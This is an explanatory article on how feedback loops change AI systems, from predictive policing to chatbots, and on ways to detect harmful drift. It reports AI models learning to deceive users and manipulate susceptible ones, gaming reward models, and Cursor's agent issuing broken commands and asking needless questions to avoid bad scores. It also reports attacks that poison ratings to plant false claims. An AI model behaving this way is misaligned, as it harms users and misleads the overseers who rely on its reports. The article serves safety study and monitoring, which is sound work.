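There are five main routes:

| Route | What changes | How soon | Where the developer could see it |
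|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on logged outcomes, such as crimes found or loans repaid | The model, for everyone | After the next retraining, from a day to months | The training records, and differences between versions |
| Ratings used as a reward in training | The model, for everyone | Usually months, but sometimes hours | The ratings, and differences between versions |
| Clicks on a recommender | What it shows, often for many users | Hours or days, depending on how often it retrains | The log of what it showed and what people clicked |
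| Stored memory | Later answers to one user, or everything a shared agent does | The next conversation or task | The stored notes, and answers with and without them |
| Context carried through a task | The rest of that conversation or task | The next message | The transcript |

Cursor, which makes a code editor, says most language model providers release a new model only every few months. Cursor releases new versions of its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, throughout the day. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains the new versions using data on whether people accept or reject its suggestions. For Composer, its programming agent, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards and produces a new version every five hours.

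The routes can also combine. If a chatbot flatters someone, the flattery stays in the conversation and may influence the next answer. The software may save a note about what the user liked, and a thumbs-up may enter the training data for the next model. Restoring the old model would undo the training but leave the note in place.

### Records that depend on the system's own decisions

Policing software sends patrols where it predicts crime, then learns from the crimes those patrols find. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model to show how this can go wrong even if every officer records crime accurately.

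The model has one officer and two areas, A and B. Each day the officer goes to A with probability *p*, A's share of all recorded crimes, and otherwise to B. The officer finds a crime with probability λA in area A or λB in area B, and adds it to the record. Crime in the other area goes unrecorded that day.

If there are *N* crimes on record, a new one from A raises A's share by (1 − *p*)/(*N* + 1), and one from B lowers it by *p*/(*N* + 1). Multiplying each change by its probability and adding them gives the average daily change in *p*:

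average change = *p*(1 − *p*)(λA − λB) / (*N* + 1)

If A has more crime, this is positive for every *p* between 0 and 1, so *p* keeps drifting upwards until all patrols go to A. Ensign and colleagues prove that this eventually happens even when the crime rates are as close as 11% and 10%. A fair division would send 52.4% of patrols to A, since 11/(11 + 10) = 0.524.

This happens because the software counts A's extra crime again each time it retrains. With patrols divided equally, 52.4% of new records come from A, which matches its share of crime. But if the police then send 52.4% of patrols there, A produces 54.8% of the next records, because it has both more crime and more patrols.

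The correction is to give each record a weight equal to the inverse of the probability of a patrol. If 90% of patrols go to A, they find an average of 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.099 crimes a day there and 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01 in B. Dividing by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.11 and 0.10, the true rates, so A's share moves towards:

λA / (λA + λB) = 0.11 / 0.21 = 52.4%

The table compares the two methods in a simplified version where the software uses only the latest round of records and each round has enough patrols for random variation to average out.

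| Retraining rounds | Patrols sent to A, no correction | Patrols sent to A, weighted records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| 10 | 72% | 52.4% |
| 25 | 92% | 52.4% |
| 50 | 99% | 52.4% |

Software that keeps all its old records changes much more slowly than software that forgets them, because each new crime makes up a smaller share of the total. If each area starts with 50 records, the average drift would bring A's share to 72% only after about 2.5 million records. The example with 11% and 10% therefore shows the direction of the error better than its speed.

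Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. They started with the 609 and 379 incidents police had recorded there, and removed old records at a rate of 1% a day. The area with more drug crime should have received 56.7% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the model moved towards sending every patrol there. With the correction, the model settled near the right share.

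Even if the two areas had the same amount of crime, the uncorrected model would not learn this. When it keeps all its records, its final division of patrols depends on the starting records and on chance. With 609 starting records for the first area and 379 for the second, the first area would probably keep getting about 62% of the patrols indefinitely.

Crimes that residents report can help because the reports may arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. If these reports get the same weight as crimes found by patrols, the busier Oakland area's share falls to about 60% by the researchers' formula, which is still above 56.7%. The researchers also tested PredPol, a real policing program, in simulations. Its predictions fluctuated wildly without the correction and stayed around the right rates with it, but were still noisy.

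The researchers' own version of the correction randomly drops records instead of weighting them. If 90% of patrols go to A, it drops 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in B. This works with software the police can't modify, but it throws away data. Weighting keeps the data but can make a few records very influential. A crime in an area that gets 1% of patrols is counted 100 times, and the data for an area that gets no patrols can't be corrected.

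Neither version fixes biased records. If officers overlook more crimes in one area, or its residents report fewer, the weights will preserve that error. Ensign and colleagues warn that their solution may fail in such cases, and real crime data provide considerable evidence that they occur.

The same problem arises when an employer learns only about the people it hired. It also arises in recommenders, whose logs must include the probability of showing each item for the correction to be applied. Cursor's Tab feature has a similar gap because it shows a suggestion only when the model is confident enough, so it gets no user feedback on the suggestions it doesn't show.

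### Predictions that change what they predict

In the policing model, patrols change the records but not the amount of crime. In other cases the prediction changes the outcome itself. A bank that considers an applicant risky may charge more interest, which makes the loan harder to repay. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such cases and works out when repeated retraining converges.

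One of their examples can be adapted to loans, using invented numbers. Suppose 70% of a high-risk group would default if the bank ignored its predictions. The bank predicts 70% and raises the group's interest rates, so 74% default. It retrains, predicts 74% and raises rates again, which brings defaults to 74.8%. After another round they reach 74.96%, and they eventually settle at 75%. The bank's prediction is then correct, but partly because the higher rates caused more people to default.

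Perdomo and colleagues call such a point stable, because retraining on the data that the model produces gives the same model again. They prove that retraining reaches a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes by a given amount. Training minimises a measure of error called the loss; γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β limits how fast the loss's slope can change as the model or data change. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of what it was.

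If the data change too much in response to a model's predictions, retraining may never settle. Suppose a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, and so many drivers take it that it jams. The app retrains and predicts a jam, so everyone avoids the road and it is clear again. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example in which retraining alternates between two answers forever.

A stable model can also be harmful, and so can the most accurate one. In the loan example, the model with the lowest average squared error predicts a default rate of 83.3% in the high-risk group, and about 76.7% then default. The model overstates the risk, but it also causes more defaults, which makes the outcome easier to predict. This reduces the squared error by more than the overstatement adds. A bank that judged its model by this measure alone would therefore choose one that causes more of its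 high-risk customers to default.

Later work has relaxed the conditions. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) covers cases where only some of the data react to the model. If half the data don't react, the other half can react twice as strongly before the guarantee fails. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, found that training on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one can make retraining settle faster and in more cases.

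The original proof does not cover neural networks, including language models, because it assumes a strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) loss. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the result to them, but needs stronger assumptions about how the data change in response to the model. A developer would also have to estimate that change, which is hard before releasing the model. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining why retraining can go wrong than for certifying that a particular chatbot is safe.

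### Tay and poisoned ratings

Some users try to corrupt a system. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. Its website promised that ["the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets"](International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). Within 24 hours Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline and apologised.

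Microsoft's chatbot Tay may have repeated some hateful statements without learning from them, although people often say it learned hatred from its users. Microsoft admitted to a "critical oversight", and Engadget's *Microsoft shows what it learned from its Tay AI's racist tirade* (2016) reports that a group of users had exploited a weakness that made Tay repeat offensive statements. A developer can stop such repetition by changing how the bot responds or by filtering its posts. If Tay had also learned from the messages, Microsoft would have had to remove them from its training data. These accounts do not make clear how much repetition and learning each contributed.

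Ratings give users a less visible way to corrupt a model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user who could only write prompts and rate responses could plant false claims in a model that the provider later trains on those ratings. The trained model then repeated the claims to other people in unrelated conversations. The researchers also used ratings to make models write insecure code and produce false financial news, and a few hundred interactions were enough for these attacks.

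To find out how much this kind of training could change a model, the researchers also put 200 false examples directly into a training set of 2,000, which an ordinary user can't do. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open ones. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the change.

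The experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, much smaller than leading chatbots. Malicious ratings also made up a tenth of the training data, whereas 200 malicious ratings among 2 million would make up 0.01%. Such a small share may offer less protection than it seems to, because Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

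*GREAT* (2025) reports that earlier studies steered models by poisoning 1–5% of the data. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) found training on human feedback surprisingly robust to one kind of false label, perhaps because honest annotators disagree so often that the training already has to tolerate errors. But it warned that the risk could grow if developers automatically used feedback from millions of untrusted users.

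A provider that bans an account for misuse could also remove that account's ratings from its training data. This works only if the provider has recorded which account gave each rating, and it may miss a careful attacker who gives misleading ratings but does nothing else that would lead to a ban.

### Training a model to please its users

Honest ratings can also do harm, because people sometimes like answers that are bad for them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a developer uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the reward.

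They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, training made answers like the well-rated ones more likely and answers like the badly rated ones less likely. The new model then talked to more simulated users, and the process repeated until the ratings stopped improving. The researchers wrote 28 variations on four situations:

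| Situation | Starting conversations | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a personal problem, as in therapy | 76,800 | Encourage drug use, theft or violence if the user wanted approval |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | 12,800 | Pretend the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure whether to do something harmful | 25,600 | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
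| A user asks about politics | 12,800 | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful answers, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers repeated that test with a mixture of users, most of whom preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It could do this even when the background information did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

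In 1,000 conversations, 20 would be with susceptible users. A model that gives everyone good advice gets lower ratings from those 20, and one that encourages everyone's worst ideas gets lower ratings from the other 980. A model gets the highest ratings overall if it can tell the two groups apart and give each the responses it prefers. Someone who read 50 of its conversations at random would find, on average, only one with a susceptible user.

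Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety training data did not help much, even when it made up 75% of the total. The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it judged harmful before each round. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking tests it led the model to stop claiming that failed bookings had worked and instead nudge people away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. GPT-4o-mini was less able to recognise this behaviour as harmful.

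Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed little change after the training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not change. When the researchers asked one of the trained models to write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Reading that reasoning might therefore wrongly reassure a reviewer.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and some of their ratings are hard to believe. In the advice tests, for example, users who did something harmful always had a good experience. The study shows that a system trained this way can learn to find and exploit a small group of users who reward harmful answers, but not how many real users would reward such answers.

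### What happens with real users

Meta has since published unusually detailed results from a product with millions of users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released the last eight to the public from August 2024 to April 2025. It trained the models partly on conversations with users and compared each new version with its predecessor in a seven-day trial. Seven of the eight released versions increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of how much active users chatted.

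The researchers found that thumbs-ups were a poor reward to train on directly. Users seldom gave one to a clarifying question but often gave one to the final answer, so a model that predicted thumbs-ups favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give one at the end of a chat, when the model was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the model also favoured flattery. OpenAI already had to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025 for excessive flattery. Meta decided to use predicted thumbs-ups only to help choose training examples, and relied mainly on trained annotators for the reward.

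Even so, active users chatted 2.9% less with the twelfth version in the public trial. A reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, had rated that version's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on Meta's internal conversations. Training had taught the system to write answers that scored well with the reward model but did not please people more. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

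Cursor ran into different problems when it trained Composer on live use. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's post, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits after the training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the model also learned to issue broken commands to avoid a bad score, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Meta's thumbs-ups had instead discouraged useful questions, so small details of what counts as success can push a model in opposite directions.

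Both companies measured whether people used or accepted the output, not whether it was good for them. A character that keeps a lonely person chatting longer would improve Meta's figures even if it did not help them. Neither set of results can therefore show how often the manipulation in the 2024 experiments happens in practice.

Some evidence suggests that people reward flattery less than researchers feared. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human judgements about pairs of answers. The share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. Much of this difference came from cases where the user was right and the model should have agreed.

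Some cases are more worrying than the averages. When users made an invalid moral claim, the difference rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, but was −2.3 points in a collection designed to include people with diverse values. The difference therefore depends heavily on who gives the feedback and what the developer asks them. Even a weak average preference isn't fully reassuring, because Williams and colleagues' model learned to exploit 2% of users while the other 98% preferred good advice.

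### Memory and context

A system's behavior can also change without retraining. Many chatbots store notes about a user and add them to later conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Including an earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even if the conversation came from a different person. Long analytical text slightly lowered it, so the length of the context does not explain the effect.

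Turning conversations into notes may make a model's flattery worse. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with models that reread the earlier chat. The memory systems produced more flattery, and the step that extracts notes from a conversation contributed substantially to the increase. A short note may record the user's opinion without the reasons to doubt it.

In tests on five models, *PersistBench* (2026) found that switching memory off greatly reduced flattery, but about 30% of answers still failed. Some of those failures may not be real, because the model that graded the answers had access to the stored beliefs and may have counted coincidental agreement as failure. Memory's effect on flattery also varies between models. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found no increase in flattery from memory profiles in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because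 that model was bad at writing them.

Memory can do more damage in an agent that acts on what it has stored. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a programming agent summarised lessons from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but 54.4% with the lessons in its context, and the success rate of harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Nobody had tried to corrupt the agent, and its underlying model had not changed.

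The researchers also wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave seven models a record of earlier actions and their ratings. A customer-service agent whose refunds had earned good ratings might offer a refund to a customer who had not asked for one. In one medical case, an agent that had earned good ratings for calming people down told someone with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. In more than 60% of cases, several leading models of the time repeated what had earned good ratings instead of doing what the user or business needed. The researchers designed these cases to expose the problem, so the figure is not an estimate of how often it happens in normal use.

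User feedback can also turn a mistaken belief into stored experience. *MemEvoBench* (2026) gives the example of a user who confirms that caffeine relieved a headache. The agent saves this as a success and may later recommend caffeine to someone who should avoid it. The mistake affects only one person if the agent keeps a separate memory for each user, but in a memory shared by many users it can spread as widely as a change to the model, and much sooner.

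Context has a similar effect within a single conversation, because models tend to copy the style of earlier messages, and this can also affect training. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from their reward model, so that it could not reward them, and then trained a chatbot on prompts from real conversations. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot had picked up the habit from earlier messages in the prompts, and training had strengthened it. Meta now removes such habits from the conversations before training on them.

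## Detecting harmful change from feedback

A model that learns from its users can get worse even though no single answer looks wrong. If a chatbot starts to flatter people in 12% of its answers instead of 10%, someone who reads a few dozen conversations will not notice. The developer has to measure the behaviour before and after each update, and then work out whether feedback caused the difference.

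### The procedure

Most of the work comes before the update goes out:

1. Choose a reference version of the system and keep it in working order.
2. Record which feedback goes into each update, including the dates it covers, the accounts it came from and how much weight it has in training.
3. Set aside a fixed collection of test prompts that never enters training, and a randomly chosen group of users who stay outside the loop.
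4. Choose the behaviours to watch, such as flattery or refusals, and measure them at regular intervals.
5. Decide in advance how large a change will raise an alarm, and who has to act on it.
6. Release the update to a small share of users first, and wait before giving it to more.
7. Keep the previous version ready, and practise switching back to it.

Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a large change that builds up over several updates. Suppose the developer tolerates a rise in the flattery rate of up to 2 points per update, and each of five updates adds 1 point. Every update passes, but the last version's rate is 5 points higher than the reference version's.

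The developer can keep some users on the reference version of the model and never train on their ratings. If the share of flattering answers rises to 12% for everyone else but stays at 10% for this group, the updates are probably responsible. If it rises in both groups, people have probably started asking different things. The developer needs about 3,800 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Users in the reference group miss out on improvements, so the developer may need to replace them from time to time and give them urgent safety fixes. If the chatbot stores memories, its behavior can also change for these users while the model stays the same.

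This comparison still doesn't separate the effect of the new feedback from the effects of everything else in an update. The most direct way to separate them is to train the update twice, once with the new feedback and once without, and run both versions on the same prompts. This takes extra computing power, but much less than training a model from scratch.

Switching back to the old version does not remove the ratings people gave the bad one. If the developer leaves them in the training data, the next update may learn the same behaviour.

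### Comparing two distributions

Developers often want to know whether the mix of requests, or of answers, has changed since a reference period. The population stability index, which lenders use to compare new loan applicants with earlier ones, reduces the difference to one number:

PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) × ln(*a*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the share of category *i* in the reference period and *a*ᵢ is its share now. Both factors in a category's term are positive if its share rises and negative if it falls, so their product is positive and any change increases the index. The table gives an invented example for a chatbot.

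| Kind of request | Reference period | Now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 40% | 30% | 0.0288 |
| Writing | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Personal advice | 20% | 30% | 0.0405 |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0693 |

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. The chatbot would therefore count as stable, although requests for personal advice have grown by half. The index is even less sensitive to rare behaviour. If the share of answers that encourage a harmful plan doubles from 1% to 2%, the index is only about 0.007.

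Small samples cause the opposite problem. With ten categories and 100 requests from each period, chance alone produces an index of about 0.18 on average. A developer can choose a better threshold by calculating the index between pairs of ordinary past weeks. The index can't be calculated if a category is empty in one of the periods, so the developer has to merge that category with another.

### Catching a slow shift

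For one important behaviour, a cumulative sum works better. It adds up small daily excesses that would each look like chance:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *b* − *k*)

*S*ₜ is the running total on day *t*, *x*ₜ is the rate measured that day, *b* is the baseline and *k* is an allowance for harmless variation. The total starts at zero and never falls below it, so a long run of good days can't hide a later problem. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a chosen level.

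Suppose flattery has a baseline of 10%, the allowance is 0.5 points and the alarm level is 4 points. If the rate rises to 12%, each day adds 12 − 10 − 0.5 = 1.5 points. The total is 1.5 on the first day, 3 on the second and 4.5 on the third, which raises the alarm. A rule that waited for one day at 14% might never have reacted. Leaving out random variation, other changes would give these results:

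| New rate | Points added each day | Day of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10.4% | None | Never |
| 11% | 0.5 | 8 |
| 12% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 15% | 4.5 | 1 |

Random variation also causes false alarms, which are more frequent when the developer checks fewer answers. With 1,000 independent answers a day, these settings would produce a false alarm roughly once every 500 days. With 200 a day, they would produce one about every 16 days, and people would soon stop taking the alarm seriously. False alarms also add up across behaviours, so a developer who watches 20 behaviours, each with one false alarm in 500 days, will get one about every 25 days.

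### When an alarm is harmless, and when a test stays silent

An alarm about inputs means people are using the system differently, which may be harmless. When students return to school every September and ask a chatbot for more help with essays, the index rises, but the answers may be as good as they were in August.

A change in the mix of requests can also raise an alarm about the model's behaviour. Suppose people use a chatbot only for programming and personal matters, and it flatters them in 5% of answers about programming and 20% of answers about personal matters. If personal questions grow from 20% to 40% of its use, its overall rate of flattery rises from 8% to 11%, even though the model has not changed. The developer can confirm this by measuring each topic separately. But more people now receive flattering advice, so the developer may still want to act.

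The more dangerous mistake is to test a model with the same kind of feedback that trained it. Suppose users reward flattery and the developer trains on their ratings. If the test set's "good" answers are those that users rated highly, or if a model trained on those ratings grades the test, a more flattering version will score better. Meta's twelfth character model had a similar problem. It scored highly on its reward model, but active users chatted with it less.

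Some of the tests therefore need a standard that user ratings can't influence. To test for flattery, the developer could write questions in which the user is plainly wrong and have experts decide what a good answer would contain. It would also have to keep these questions secret from the people who train the model, and add new ones as usage changes.

### How an update made GPT-4o too flattering

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model it then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model praised users too much and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to its focus on short-term feedback. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

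OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and likely to please the user. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data, changes to memory and other changes. Each change looked useful when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

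OpenAI calls this an early assessment. Neither account reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI had also seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The update went through four kinds of check before its release:

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the update |
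|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | None of the tests required for release tracked flattery |
| Safety tests | Did not block the release | They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the other results |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | It measured ratings, preferences and use |

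The trial was a weak check on the new reward because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to collect thumbs-ups would probably do well in the trial. Only the experts noticed anything, and their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but that work had not become part of the release process.

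OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, finished releasing it to all users the next day, and then monitored early use for two days. By Sunday the model's flattery was clearly a problem. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, to reduce it. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

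The rollback worked well, but a slower release would have exposed fewer people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If OpenAI had held the release at 1% of users for those two days, about 5 million people would have had the new version. That would have been more than enough people to measure flattery, though OpenAI would still have needed a method for measuring it.

After the episode, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good. It was adding tests for flattery to its release process, and it planned to give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates and describe their known limitations. It also promised to base training more on users' long-term satisfaction. That could help if people come to regret flattering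 advice, but someone who never discovers that the advice was bad may stay satisfied.

### What an earlier study of ChatGPT measured

People outside a company can also compare two versions of a model if both are still available. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their first draft appeared in July, and Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had got worse at certain tasks.

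*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* disputed that reading. One task in the draft asked whether a number was prime, and all 500 numbers tested were prime. When the critics added 500 numbers that were not prime, they found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime". Because the draft had tested only primes, this change in guessing appeared as a collapse in accuracy.

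The draft also tested whether the models' code would run exactly as written, but not whether it was correct. The June version of GPT-4 added text around its code, so its output failed this test more often even if the code was good. The critics concluded that the models' behaviour had changed, but that the draft did not show they had lost any ability.

Chen and colleagues then revised the paper, testing 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The critics' composite numbers had no factors below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random, and many were therefore even or ended in 5. That may be why the March version of GPT-4 did much better in the revised paper than in the critics' test.

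The length of the answers shows more clearly what changed. The researchers had told the models to think step by step, but the June version of GPT-4 skipped the steps and just answered, so its average answer to the prime questions fell from 638 characters in March to about four. The instruction had raised GPT-4's accuracy by 24.4 points in March but made almost no difference in June. For a business whose product relied on that instruction, this could be as bad as a loss of ability.

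The results also depended on which behaviours the researchers tested. GPT-4 got better at questions that required combining several facts but became less willing to answer sensitive ones. *ChatLog* (2023), an earlier project, tested ChatGPT monthly and daily on questions from 21 benchmarks. According to Chen and colleagues, it found only small shifts on common benchmarks, mostly below 5%. A developer that watches only standard test scores could therefore miss large changes in other behaviours.

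Chen and colleagues also counted how often the two versions gave different answers to the same question. This is useful because accuracy can stay the same while many answers change. If a new version corrects 100 mistakes in 1,000 questions and makes 100 new ones, its accuracy is unchanged, but different users now get wrong answers.

Outsiders could not tell from any of this whether feedback caused the changes, because OpenAI had not said what went into each update.

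### Microsoft's detectors for risky answers

For a chatbot that people use as a companion, the harm may build up over months and depend on the person, so a developer can't measure it directly from the conversations. In November 2026, researchers at Microsoft proposed tracking what the model does instead. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, defined eight behaviours that could plausibly contribute to psychological harm. In four of them, the model claims to have consciousness, human experiences, a body or emotions. In the others, it:

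- tells users that it needs them to stay or come back
- presents itself as better than human relationships
- promises to agree with them whatever happens
- helps them invade someone else's privacy

The researchers used AI models to produce 47,062 answers, many of them to prompts designed to provoke these behaviours. Other models judged each answer for each behaviour, which gave 373,873 usable labels. Of these labels, 2.7% were positive. One person checked 2,959 labels and agreed with 92.4% of them.

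The preferred detector is a cascade of a small classifier and a language model. On answers labelled by a person, it had a precision of 86% and a recall of 76%, averaged over the eight behaviours, compared with 80% and 78% for the language model alone. On a sample of 10,066 ordinary chatbot answers, the cascade needed 97.1% fewer calls to the language model, which makes regular measurement much more affordable.

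The researchers also ran the cascade on 705 conversations from a study of people whose chats involved delusions. It flagged 14.9% of the chatbot's 6,237 answers. The flags came in clusters. After a model claimed to have emotions, it was about 3.6 times as likely as usual to do so again in its next answer. After it told a user that it needed them, it was 7.3 times as likely as usual to repeat that in its next answer.

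Because of this clustering, a thousand answers from 100 long conversations contain less information than a thousand from separate conversations. One unusual conversation can produce many flags, so the daily flag rate varies more and false alarms become more common. The developer can avoid this by sampling one answer from each conversation.

An imperfect detector can still track a trend if its error rates stay the same. If its recall stays at 76% and a behaviour becomes twice as common, the number of true flags will also double. But an update can change the error rates. On conversations with the companion app Replika, the language-model detector flagged 26.7% of answers for claiming a body, and many of these contained stage directions from role-play, such as a hug between asterisks. If an update made a chatbot role-play more often, the measured rate might rise even if the chatbot did not seriously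 claim to have a body any more often.

In the paper's results, the cascade flagged 1.5% of the ordinary answers, and the language model alone flagged 0.4%. This is hard to explain because the cascade flags an answer only if the language model also flags it, so it should not flag more than the language model does, apart from some random variation in the language model's verdicts.

Akpinar and colleagues tested the detectors on fixed collections of conversations and have not yet used them to track a live system across updates. They also don't know which patterns predict harm to a user, and they warn against using the flags to judge individual users.

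### Reward Reports

A developer also needs a record of what it was trying to achieve, or it may not recognise a harmful change. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) proposed a document for this purpose in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. Many developers already publish model cards, which describe a model's intended use and test results. The researchers argue that model cards describe a fixed model and leave out why its designers chose a particular goal and what evidence would change their minds.

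A Reward Report has six sections, which cover who runs the system, what it optimises, whom it affects, how it works, how the developer tested it and how the developer will maintain it. The developer keeps the report up to date while the system is in use. The developer also sets a date for the next review and lists events that would bring it forward, such as a measure crossing a safety threshold. A changelog records each update and the reason for it.

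The report also separates the measures that the system optimises from "oversight metrics", which the developer watches but does not reward. For GPT-4o, thumbs-ups would have been an optimised measure, and flattery could have been an oversight metric. Writing this down before the update might have led someone to ask how OpenAI was measuring flattery.

Gilbert and colleagues wrote an example Reward Report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 to learn from public feedback. Working with its designers, they asked how often Meta would retrain it, what outputs would make Meta take it offline, and who could veto its public operation. A related policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), expresses the hope that such reports will eventually become part of certification. The examples illustrate the idea but do not test whether teams that keep these reports notice harmful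 changes any sooner.

### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) includes much of the same procedure in its guidance for medical software. A manufacturer normally needs new permission to make a significant change to an authorised device, but it can request that permission in advance with a predetermined change control plan. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA asks for a list of planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The current version, issued in August 2025, has the same three parts.

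The 2024 text recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one, which would catch a series of small losses. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria beforehand and keeps the test data away from the people who develop the model. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the problem, it records the failure and does not release the change. The guidance also suggests that the manufacturer explain how it will monitor different groups of patients and whether it can restore an earlier version. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan will probably need new permission for a significant change.

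Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). About 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for, including how the manufacturer would tell users about changes.

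One manufacturer has described a change it made under such a plan. Fibresolve reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, whose data had not been used in training. The new version identified 37 of the 83 patients who had the disease, and the old version identified 34. The new version also correctly ruled out the disease in slightly more of the other patients.

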